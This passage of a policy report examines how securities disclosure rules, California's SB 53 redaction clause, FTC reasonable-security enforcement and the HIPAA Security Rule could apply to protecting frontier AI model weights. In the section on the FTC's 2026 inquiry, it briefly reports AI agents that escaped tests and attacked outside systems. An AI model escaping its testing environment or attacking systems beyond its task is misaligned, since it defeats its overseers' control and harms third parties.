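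Both rules were in force in June 2026, and the SEC was reviewing them as part of a wider effort to cut disclosure requirements. In late November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) described a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K as still under way. The SEC's proposals by then concerned other subjects, including executive pay, quarterly reports and shareholder proposals. Peirce is now part of the commission's majority, which improves the trade associations' chances.

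The SEC has already withdrawn a heavier proposed duty, which would have required investment companies and advisers to write cybersecurity policies as well as report significant incidents, according to CyberScoop's *SEC withdrawals cyber rules for investment companies advisers*.

### Who would punish an AI developer

Most of this evidence comes from breaches of personal data. Model weights aren't personal data, so state breach-notification laws generally don't require a developer to report that a thief has copied its model unless the thief also took customers' information. The state frontier AI laws seldom require such a report either, and are closer to Item 106 than to the breach laws. The studies of server software, breaches and investment all test a duty to announce incidents, so they provide little support for a duty to publish descriptions of security practices.

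Customers would also have less reason to punish a developer for losing model weights than a retailer for losing their card numbers, which exposes them to fraud. The developer's customers can go on using the same model at the same price, and those who want to leave have only a few comparable developers to choose from.

Reputational damage can be slight even when a breach does expose customers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, studied 43 firms and found that measures of brand power and familiarity rose by 13 to 22 per cent after an average-sized breach (FDD, 2020). Familiarity may rise because the company is in the news. After 11 of the largest breaches, the same measures fell by 14 to 18 per cent. The theft of a frontier model would be major news and might have an effect like that of the largest breaches, but only if the public found out about it.

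Lawsuits are a weak threat too. A lawyer quoted by Murciano-Goroff warned that even in cases of identity theft, an individual customer may struggle to trace the harm to one company's leak. Victims of a cyberattack would find it even harder to prove that the attackers used a stolen model and that the attack would have failed without it. An insurer that expects few successful claims has little reason to raise the developer's premium to cover them.

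Pressure from the stock market depends on who owns the developer. The SEC's rules apply to public companies, so a privately held developer files nothing under them. A company as large and varied as Alphabet or Microsoft would have to disclose the theft of a model only if the theft was material to investors in the whole business. It might be material if a rival sold a cheap copy of the model, but might not be if a foreign intelligence service quietly used one.

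A private developer that went public would come under the SEC's rules, if those rules remain in force. But *Less Is More* (Seyfarth, 2026) describes proposals from May 2026 that would put a newly listed company in a lighter reporting category for at least its first five years. Companies in that category would not need an outside auditor to attest to their internal controls over financial reporting. Such an audit can expose weaknesses in a company's IT systems, though it doesn't test weight security.

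There are also too few frontier developers for anyone to repeat Murciano-Goroff's comparison. He needed thousands of websites to detect an improvement of about 2 per cent. A modest effect would be undetectable among a handful of companies that are all changing their security for other reasons. Lawmakers who adopt a disclosure duty for weights may therefore never learn whether it improved security.

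The best reply is that employees matter more than customers as readers of these disclosures. They read what their company publishes and know whether it is true. An engineer who sees that anyone in the company can copy the weights can compare this with a published statement that access is limited. Because the state laws bind a large developer to its own framework, the engineer's complaint would be stronger than a disagreement about good practice. Skilled researchers are also scarce and can easily find work elsewhere, so the company has some reason to care what they think of it.

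Governments read these documents as regulators and as customers, and a ministry could refuse to buy from a developer whose description lacked detail. Investors also have an interest in them, and the fall in the cost of equity after the breach laws suggests that investors respond when companies take precautions.

This reply is strongest for employees. A government with a large contract or an investor with a billion dollars at stake can ask for a confidential briefing, and will learn more from it than from anything the developer would publish. Public disclosure adds most for people who can't demand a briefing, including journalists, smaller customers and outside researchers. They have less power over the company, however, and can react only to what it discloses. If the developer says only that it uses "industry-standard access controls", they can't compare its practices with another developer's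 or check the claim against the facts. They would need to know how many people can reach the weights and what stops one of them from copying the files, but those details would also help an attacker.

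## California's redaction rule and the risk of informing attackers

According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of its redactions, as far as the reasons for them allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

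SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may be able to conceal that one administrator can copy the weights, but it is not allowed to claim that nobody can. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

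This rule is hard to enforce because SB 53 does not require developers to give the state their unredacted frameworks. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, and the evidence might be in the redacted part. The most likely source of that evidence is an employee, since California law protects employees who report violations.

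SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given officials more access by letting the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee also says that legislators removed independent audits, due to start in 2030, from SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said the redactions were meant to protect intellectual property.

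New York and Illinois use almost the same redaction clause, but New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a state office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Illinois law gives independent auditors access to unredacted text starting in 2028.

### What three developers publish about weight security

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It had already given some of its most specific public information about weight security in May, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It said then that it used more than 100 security controls and described a few, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. It also restricted outbound network traffic, according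 to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the first under its rewritten policy, is more than 100 pages long. About two of those pages cover weight security, and Anthropic redacted even the title of the appendix before them. The company explains in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its safety and security goals, that it made cuts partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections.

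Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) focuses more on the level of protection than on particular controls. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. It applies parts of the company's older Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The 2025 version of the older framework lists practices such as layered defences, access management and outside security audits, but does not match them to RAND's levels.

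These documents give readers some information. Google DeepMind's targets show which attackers it thinks a given model should be protected against, and Anthropic has said which attackers its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover. But readers can't tell a strong security programme from a weak one, because a developer that requires two people to approve access to every copy of its weights could publish the same sentence as one that forgot to secure its backups. General statements also don't show how many exceptions managers have granted, or whether hired hackers have tested the developer's defences.

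Having a security section doesn't distinguish developers either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists weight security among the elements they share. California could ask for more detail, since the law doesn't specify how much is required. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make.

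### Does disclosure give attackers a roadmap?

Companies often object that describing their security would help attackers plan a theft. A thief who knows that a developer limits outgoing data can copy the weights out slowly or bribe someone to carry them out on a drive, and one who knows which systems lack a security control can start with those. The objection is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

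| What the developer reveals | Invented example | Use to an attacker | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker class it defends against | "We aim to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not leading states." | Slight, though it may encourage attackers outside the class | Can compare developers' aims |
| The controls it uses | "Two employees must approve any export of weights." | Moderate, because it rules out some routes | Can see whether a basic precaution is missing |
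| How it configured them | "The alarm sounds when one account moves 50 gigabytes in a day." | High, because the thief can stay below the limit | Can judge quality, given enough expertise |

Computer scientists tend to believe that secrecy adds little security, while soldiers tend to believe that it adds a great deal. Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that both can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

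Secrecy works best against a first attack. It protects less if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, and more if defenders can change the defence between attempts. Hiding a popular program's design doesn't protect it for long, because attackers can probe the program on their own computers as often as they like. Publishing the design also lets thousands of outside programmers find and report flaws.

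A developer's internal network is a mixed case under Swire's model. Attackers can probe its public website repeatedly, but they may be able to set off an alarm only once on the servers that hold the weights. Few outsiders could help fix those servers, because outsiders can't inspect or change them. The alarm's settings are therefore worth hiding. A list of controls is more useful to defenders, because other developers can copy good ideas from it, although they could also share those ideas privately. Hiding the attacker class would be hard to justify on security grounds, because it describes an aim rather than a defence.

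Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) adds that organisations also decide what to reveal according to whether it helps or hurts them against competitors. Competition and security can favour different choices, and SB 53 permits redactions for both reasons. A reader who sees a redacted passage may not be able to tell whether the developer is protecting a security measure, protecting a trade secret or concealing a weakness in its security.

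The redaction rule is hardest to apply when the text would reveal an embarrassing gap in a developer's security. A description of weak security is more useful to a thief than a description of strong security, so the developer with the worst protection has the best argument that it must cut the text. That argument would be true, but the redactions would leave the public with the least information about the company whose security was most worrying.

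Redaction may also do little against the most capable attackers. Anthropic writes that it may become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, yet it shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board, and the trust that helps choose the board. A foreign intelligence service that recruited any one of them could read it. Redaction still helps against criminals without a source inside the company, who have to rely on what it publishes, and even the unredacted roadmap may omit the most sensitive settings.

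### The evidence on disclosure and attacks

The SEC accepted part of the roadmap objection when it adopted its cybersecurity rules in 2023. Its 2022 proposal would have required companies to describe their cybersecurity "policies and procedures" each year, including what they did to prevent and detect incidents and how they planned to recover. Commenters warned that attackers would use this information. The final rule requires companies to describe their "processes" instead, which the SEC said was partly to keep operational details from attackers. It also drops the specific items on prevention, detection and recovery. Companies must still say, for example, whether they use outside assessors.

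The SEC made this change as a precaution. It noted in its economic analysis that academic research had so far provided no evidence that more detailed disclosures of cyber risk would necessarily lead to more attacks.

*The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (2013), by Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, compared what companies wrote about security risks in their annual reports with later news of breaches. Companies that discussed how they reduced the risks were less likely to have a breach announced afterwards. This is the opposite of what the argument that disclosure gives attackers a roadmap predicts, but it doesn't show that disclosure is safe. Companies with good security have more to say about it, which could hide a small harmful effect of disclosure. Annual reports are also usually too vague to guide an attacker.

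Research on software flaws gives the objection more support. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws disclosed fully to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that spread to more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks didn't change. An attacker can act directly on a software flaw, so it is much closer to a configuration than to a list of controls.

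The two studies are consistent with the distinction between general and specific disclosure, though neither tested it. They give a legislature little reason to let developers hide which attackers they defend against, but some reason to let them hide the settings. The evidence is thinnest for lists of controls, which a framework would need to contain for readers to compare companies' precautions.

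### Telling the regulator more than the public

A regulator could read the full text in confidence while the public sees a summary. The EU's Code of Practice already works this way. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office access to an unredacted framework and publish a summary if one is needed. As a result, OpenAI uses the same document as its framework in California and as the public summary of its separate Safety and Security Framework in Europe.

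New York nearly adopted a similar arrangement. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The 2026 amendment removed that requirement.

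Federal law has stronger models for protecting the information officials receive. In 1980 Congress created a category for nuclear sites called Safeguards Information, which includes details of a plant's security plan, guards and alarms. People generally need a background check and a work-related reason to see it, and anyone who discloses it without permission risks civil or criminal penalties. The Department of Homeland Security used a similar category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, until its authority over high-risk chemical sites lapsed in 2023. This category exempted sites' vulnerability assessments and security plans from federal and state open-records laws.

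The state AI laws have only pieces of such a system. California exempts three kinds of documents from its public-records law: incident reports, assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and certain employee reports. It doesn't exempt frameworks, so a legislature that wanted officials to receive the unredacted versions should probably add them. New York's exemption has the same gap, which could matter if its new office starts to collect frameworks. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might cover some of the text, but developers would want more certainty.

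Confidential disclosure also creates a new target, because an office holding every frontier developer's complete security plans would be valuable to attackers and might be less well defended than the developers themselves. Illinois reduces this danger by letting developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without copying it or taking notes. State inspectors could work under the same conditions, although relying on memory would make it harder for them to compare developers. At present, Illinois officials receive only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

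The public would no longer be able to check the regulator. If officials accepted a poor security plan, outside experts couldn't point out the mistake, and the developer could present official silence as approval. Secrecy can also exclude people who need the information. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, contacted 15 local emergency planning committees, which help firefighters and other responders prepare for chemical accidents. It found that 13 of them had no access to the chemical programme's data in the department's online system.

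Under a law modelled on the nuclear Safeguards Information rules, an engineer who told a newspaper about a missing security control might commit an offence. SB 53 protects certain disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to journalists. A legislature that copied the nuclear penalties would need to keep protecting disclosures to those official recipients.

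The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes an annual report to Congress on its security inspections, including how many mock attacks exposed inadequate protection, but withholds details that could reveal plants' defences. Such totals would work less well for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers might guess which one had failed.

A regulator could instead publish each developer's name, the class of attacker it defends against, and the overall result of its latest independent test. The public could then compare developers without learning how their defenses work. A failed result would still invite attackers, so the regulator would have to delay publishing it until the developer had fixed the problem, much as researchers often withhold details of a software flaw until a patch is ready. If the fix took years, the public might have to wait that long for the result.

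## The FTC and the duty of reasonable security

A legislature can also require only reasonable care and leave a regulator or court to decide, usually after a breach, whether a company's security was good enough. The main American example is the data-security duty that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, derived from a statute with no mention of security.

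### From unfair trading to hacked databases

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition, and in 1938 gave it power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that harm consumers. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined. According to the Third Circuit Court of Appeals in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a Senate committee had considered listing the unfair practices but concluded that people could always invent more.

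Under a test Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company claimed about its security with what it did.

The FTC first pursued companies for deceptive claims about their security. In 2002 it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of its Passport login service, as Milch and Bieler (2020) recount in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*. A few years later it started to treat poor security as unfair in itself. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank, examined 47 cases from 2002 to 2024 that relied only on the FTC's powers over deceptive and unfair practices.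 In 44 of them the complaint was based on "reasonable" security, and in 20 it faulted the company for storing data unencrypted.

A complaint typically lists several failures and alleges that, "taken together", they unreasonably exposed consumers' data. The FTC doesn't say which of them would have been enough alone. Companies can therefore use past complaints as a rough guide to what to avoid, but not as a list of required measures.

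### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the complaint, Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel the user name and password were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Wyndham also failed to look for the malware from an earlier attack, which the hackers used again.

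In August 2015, the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. Wyndham had insisted that no existing FTC ruling deserved the court's deference, so the court interpreted the statute for itself and held that Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant. A civil law about business conduct requires little notice, so it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

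The court read the statute as requiring a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm consumers can't avoid at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost them. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham's was not one of them. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at all at critical points, and hackers had broken in twice before the third attack. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses in 2007 and a 2006 complaint that made very similar allegations against another company, CardSystems.

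Wyndham also objected that it was the victim of a crime. The court answered that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm done by criminals. It did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, because the appeal came before any trial.

### LabMD and the order that a court couldn't enforce

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager's computer had a file-sharing program, against company policy, and the program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to receive a copy. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

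The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, voided the order. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new programme lacked some measure, x. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. The judge could not determine from the order which of them was right. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was running the company's security. Tjoflat concluded that the order must be specific because a company that violates an order risks heavy penalties.

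The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was unfair, so the decision did not make careless security lawful. It also suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. The two cases are therefore compatible. The FTC can accuse a company under a general standard, but a court will enforce the resulting order only if it sets out something closer to a prescriptive duty.

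### Later orders and the Safeguards Rule

In January 2020 the FTC described how it had changed its orders in the previous year. The orders now named particular safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and yearly training, chosen to fix the problems in the complaint. Outside assessors had to gather their own evidence, and every two years the FTC could reject the assessor. A senior officer had to certify compliance annually, and the board had to see the security programme. In support, the FTC cited research that found 35 per cent fewer breaches where a security executive belonged to top management. However, the research measured only reported breaches, and companies that already cared about security may have been more likely to promote such an executive.

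Milch and Bieler noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the orders' security requirements, a change the FTC's account left out. The orders instead listed things that the company must do "at a minimum". Milch and Bieler object that a company still can't know what else the FTC might want, and that the FTC would have to fall back on reasonableness to explain any extra demand. They are right about the extra demands, but the named safeguards are still an improvement, because a judge can find out whether a company encrypted its files without choosing between two experts.

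The FTC has made a similar change in its Safeguards Rule, which covers financial firms outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers. The 2003 version was mostly a plan-based duty. A firm had to put someone in charge of security, assess its risks, adopt and test safeguards, supervise its suppliers and revise the programme as needed. In 2021 the FTC added specific controls, including encryption, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and either continuous monitoring or regular testing. A firm can use an alternative to encryption or multi-factor authentication if the person in charge of its security approves. Congress had told the FTC to write standards for these firms. For most other companies, the duty of reasonable security still comes from individual cases.

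### The enforcement record

The FTC (2024) counted 89 data-security cases by the end of 2023, or about four a year. Almost all ended in settlements. The usual order lasted twenty years and required a security programme with an outside assessment every two years.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair security practice. A court can impose a penalty if the company knowingly breaks an FTC rule or violates an existing order, and in 2018 the maximum for violating an order was $41,484 per violation or per day. The FTC's *2020 Privacy and Data Security Update* (2021) asked Congress for wider power to seek penalties. Without that power, a company that isn't yet under an order risks little by breaching the duty beyond legal costs, bad publicity and the prospect of years of assessments.

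In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, whose software held the data of more than 10 million students. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* reports that hackers had used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. A supplier had warned the company about many weaknesses in 2020. Illuminate must now review who has access to its systems, use multi-factor authentication and delete data it doesn't need. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC tightened the deletion terms after public comments.

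At about the same time, the FTC settled with Illusory Systems, which moves digital assets between blockchains. In 2022, Illusory lost more than $100 million in assets through a flaw in its code. It must build a way to pause transfers quickly if the system behaves unexpectedly. Both orders last ten years instead of the usual twenty.

Cases take years, even when the company settles.

| Company | End of breach or exposure | FTC complaint | Result |
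|---|---|---|---|
| LabMD | May 2008 | August 2013 | Order in July 2016, voided in 2018 |
| Wyndham | Late 2009 | June 2012 | Appeals court let the case proceed, August 2015 |
| Illuminate | January 2022 | December 2025 | Final order in June 2026 |

### What would be reasonable for model weights?

The Third Circuit's cost-benefit analysis resembles the Gordon-Loeb calculation, except that it counts consumers' losses instead of the company's. In principle, it could require a developer to spend much more on security than its own interests justify, to the extent that the losses to outsiders fell on consumers.

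The FTC has mostly pursued companies that failed to take cheap precautions. Its complaint against CardSystems faulted the company for not using "simple, low-cost and readily available" defences. A developer that let a former employee keep access to the weights would clearly risk a complaint, but one that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service despite good ordinary security probably would not. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and a court is unlikely to call a company unreasonable for failing to achieve it.

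The difficult cases lie between those two, around SL3 and SL4. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, but only a few companies train frontier models. If all of them give hundreds of engineers access to the weights, each can cite the others in its defence. DFRLab's list of unreasonable practices is little help with insiders, because the study excluded insider cases.

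Under the law of negligence, which Tjoflat identified as the source of the FTC's standard, a company can be liable even if it followed industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. A court could reason the same way about isolated research networks. But radios were cheap and already on the market, whereas Anthropic's networks were still prototypes in October 2026, and the company was still measuring how much they slowed its researchers.

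One careful developer can change what counts as reasonable security for the rest. The FTC could now cite Anthropic's published measures, such as its default block on outbound traffic, as ones a frontier company can afford. The FTC could then raise the standard by pointing to existing practice. Developers also have a reason to publish less if they think lawyers for a rival or the FTC will use the information against them.

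### Does stealing weights injure consumers?

The FTC can protect people who are not a company's own customers. It acted for patients in the case of LabMD, whose clients were doctors, and for students in the case of Illuminate, whose clients were schools. The injury doesn't have to involve personal data either, since Illusory's users lost financial assets. Model weights are different because they belong to the developer, and a thief who copies them takes nothing from a consumer.

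Consumers would suffer only if someone then used the model for fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon. The Third Circuit's view of foreseeable crimes would help the FTC, especially as developers' frameworks discuss this kind of misuse. Proving that injury was *likely* would be harder. In LabMD's case, an administrative judge found no likely injury from a file that had been open to strangers for months. The commissioners disagreed, and the appeals court did not settle the question. If the thief were a government that wanted to study the model or use it for espionage, the main harm would be to national security, which is not obviously an injury to consumers.

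A deception case avoids most of this. If a developer claimed that two people must approve every export of its weights, but one person could export them alone, the FTC could act before any attack. It would still need to show that the claim could mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Customers who receive the same service either way may not care how the weights are secured. SB 53's separate ban on false statements fits the problem better, and so might a duty of care written for AI developers, which senators discussed in 2026.

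### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

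In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The reports focus on AI agents that escaped tests and attacked outside systems. They do not mention weight theft, although the request for documents on security incidents could well produce evidence of it. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the inquiry.

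### A standard that lasts but arrives late

The FTC has applied the 1938 wording to default passwords, badly stored cloud credentials and faulty blockchain code without Congress having to rewrite it. A list of required controls written in 2005 would have needed several revisions to cover the same problems. Congress also didn't need to know anything about computer security, though the FTC needs to know a good deal when it brings a case.

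The drawback is that companies learn what the standard requires from other companies' breaches. DFRLab considers 47 cases in two decades of fast technological change too few to explain the standard well. Retailers can at least learn from thousands of others that hold similar data, but there are so few frontier developers that the FTC might bring its first complaint about weights only after someone had stolen a leading model. If the case took as long as Illuminate's, the final order would come more than four years after the theft, when the stolen model would probably be obsolete.

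The FTC could act before any weights are stolen, because the statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury as well as those that already have. The 2026 subpoenas show that it can demand a developer's internal documents without a theft. It could also publish a guide to protecting weights. Its 2007 guide was not binding, but the Third Circuit counted it against Wyndham because it warned against many of the practices in the complaint.

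A useful guide would require expertise that the FTC may not have. Milch and Bieler describe a long-running debate over whether the FTC has the skills and staff even for ordinary consumer data. A binding rule would be even harder to produce, because the FTC must usually follow a slower procedure than other agencies do. Congress has relaxed that procedure only for particular subjects, such as children's privacy.

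## The HIPAA Security Rule and the ageing of mandated controls

In 1996 the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write binding security standards for electronic health records within 18 months. Congress has never given the FTC a similar instruction for most of the companies it polices. HHS published a draft in 1998 and the final Security Rule in February 2003, about five years after the deadline. These dates come from HHS's 2025 proposal to rewrite the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*.

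The rule covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. Mitch and colleagues put the number of these organisations at more than a million.

### Required and addressable controls

The rule requires each organisation to start with an analysis of the risks to its electronic records. It then lists security measures, which HHS marked either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must adopt every required measure. For an addressable measure, it first decides whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate, given its risks, its existing security and the cost. If it decides against the measure, it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate. An organisation can therefore lawfully document its reasons and add no new protection, although HHS maintains that none of the measures is optional.

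HHS added the addressable category after receiving comments on its draft. Commenters said that organisations differed too much in size, equipment and risk for one solution to suit them all, and that technology was changing so fast that specific requirements could soon be obsolete. HHS therefore kept its wording "as generic as possible". It couldn't easily borrow the details, because the health care industry had no standard that covered every aspect of securing electronic records. The result was a plan-based duty with some prescriptive parts.

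### How the wording dated

Encryption is one of the addressable measures. HHS now says that most software includes it and that affordable products can add it where it is missing, so nearly every organisation should already encrypt its records. In theory, the rule could come to require encryption without being amended, because a clinic that could honestly call it too expensive in 2003 could no longer do so in 2025. In practice, the duty tightened only if the clinic repeated its analysis and somebody checked the answer.

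Commenters had worried that the rule would tie hospitals to obsolete technology, and HHS avoided that by not naming any specific technology. The encryption clause still aged in an unexpected way, because the permission to go without encryption outlasted the main reason for it.

In 2021, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals exposed another weakness in the rule when it threw out a $4.3 million fine against the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center. HHS had imposed the fine after a thief took an unencrypted laptop and two people lost unencrypted USB drives. The court threw it out partly because the rule calls for "a mechanism" to encrypt records, and the hospital had one, even though nobody had used it on those devices. HHS lists court decisions among its reasons for revising the rule.

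The wording on authentication is just as general. Organisations must have procedures to verify that people who seek access to records are who they claim to be. The wording covers security keys and fingerprint readers without amendment, but it does not state that a password alone is no longer enough for a hospital.

| Date | The Security Rule | Health care and attacks on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2003 | HHS drafts and issues the rule | The industry relies mostly on paper records |
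| 2008 | No change | Fewer than 10 per cent of non-federal acute-care hospitals have a basic electronic record system |
| 2013 | HHS makes contractors directly liable | By 2015, 96 per cent of these hospitals have a certified system |
| 2016 to 2022 | No change | Reported breaches that affect 500 or more people rise by 87 per cent |
| 2019 to 2023 | No change | Large breaches that involve hacking rise by 239 per cent, and ransomware by 278 per cent |
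| January 2025 | HHS proposes a rewrite | In a recent survey, 92 per cent of organisations report a cyberattack in the past year |

HHS may amend the rule as often as once a year, but it has done so only once in more than two decades, and that revision left encryption addressable. Hacking breaches more than tripled in about four years. The comparison is rough because the breach figures measure reported attacks, not new methods. Some of the original text also covers newer attacks. For example, the 2003 rule's measure for guarding against malicious software applies to ransomware.

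### The 2025 proposal

HHS published its proposed rewrite on 6 January 2025. It would abolish the addressable category and, with limited exceptions, make every measure mandatory. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* lists the main additions:

- encryption and multi-factor authentication
- an inventory of the organisation's technology and a map of its network
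- a scan for known weaknesses at least every six months
- a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in, at least every 12 months
- a review of the risk analysis and an audit of compliance, both at least every 12 months
- written verification from contractors, at least every 12 months, that they have certain technical safeguards in place

Organisations would have 240 days from publication of the final rule to comply. HHS estimated that compliance would cost $9 billion in the first year, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule*. Spread over a million organisations, that is about $9,000 each, though a hospital would presumably pay far more than a small practice.

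HHS also says that most existing obligations would not change substantially, because the new text mainly spells out what a competent organisation should already do. For example, an organisation already has to know what equipment it has and where its records go to produce an accurate risk analysis. HHS's claim is hard to reconcile with a $9 billion cost unless many organisations have not been doing what HHS thinks the rule already requires. If so, either they could not tell from the general wording what was required, or they ignored it because nobody checked.

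The cost is also large compared with what organisations lose from breaches. HHS cites a study that found a health care breach costs the affected organisation almost $10.1 million on average. At that average, the new rule would have to prevent about 890 breaches to recover its first-year cost, but HHS received only 721 reports of large breaches in fiscal year 2023. The case for the rule therefore depends on savings in later years and on preventing harm to other people. HHS cites a 2023 study of a medical centre that saw more ambulances, longer waits and more patients leaving without treatment when an unaffiliated neighbour suffered a cyberattack.

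More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal because of its cost and timetable. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that critics also object to the loss of flexibility. In a cyber strategy published in early 2026, the White House warned against reducing defence to "a costly checklist". Paula Stannard directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule. She replied to the complaints that "there's a very high cost of doing nothing", but said that HHS had not decided which of the changes, if any, to adopt, and that the existing rule's flexibility fitted the administration's approach well.

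In late 2026 the old rule was still in force, and HHS had neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal. In its regulatory agenda, the government had moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long-term action". HHS issued changes to its separate HIPAA privacy rule on 16 November 2026, almost six years after proposing them, according to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026). If the security proposal took as long, hospitals would still be working under the 2013 text at the end of the decade.

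### Who checked

In the rule's early years, HHS relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves and investigated when it received a complaint or breach report. The Office for Civil Rights did not begin proactive audits until 2011, with a pilot covering 115 organisations. Mitch and colleagues write that the audits found widespread non-compliance, and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

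The Office for Civil Rights audited another 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that these audits covered at most 8 of the 180 items in the audit protocol. Only two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. The Office for Civil Rights chose them because organisations had struggled with them in the pilot. The choice was sensible, since the rest of the rule depends on the risk analysis. But the auditors worked from documents and tested no physical or technical safeguards, so they did not check whether a hospital encrypted its records or who could log in.

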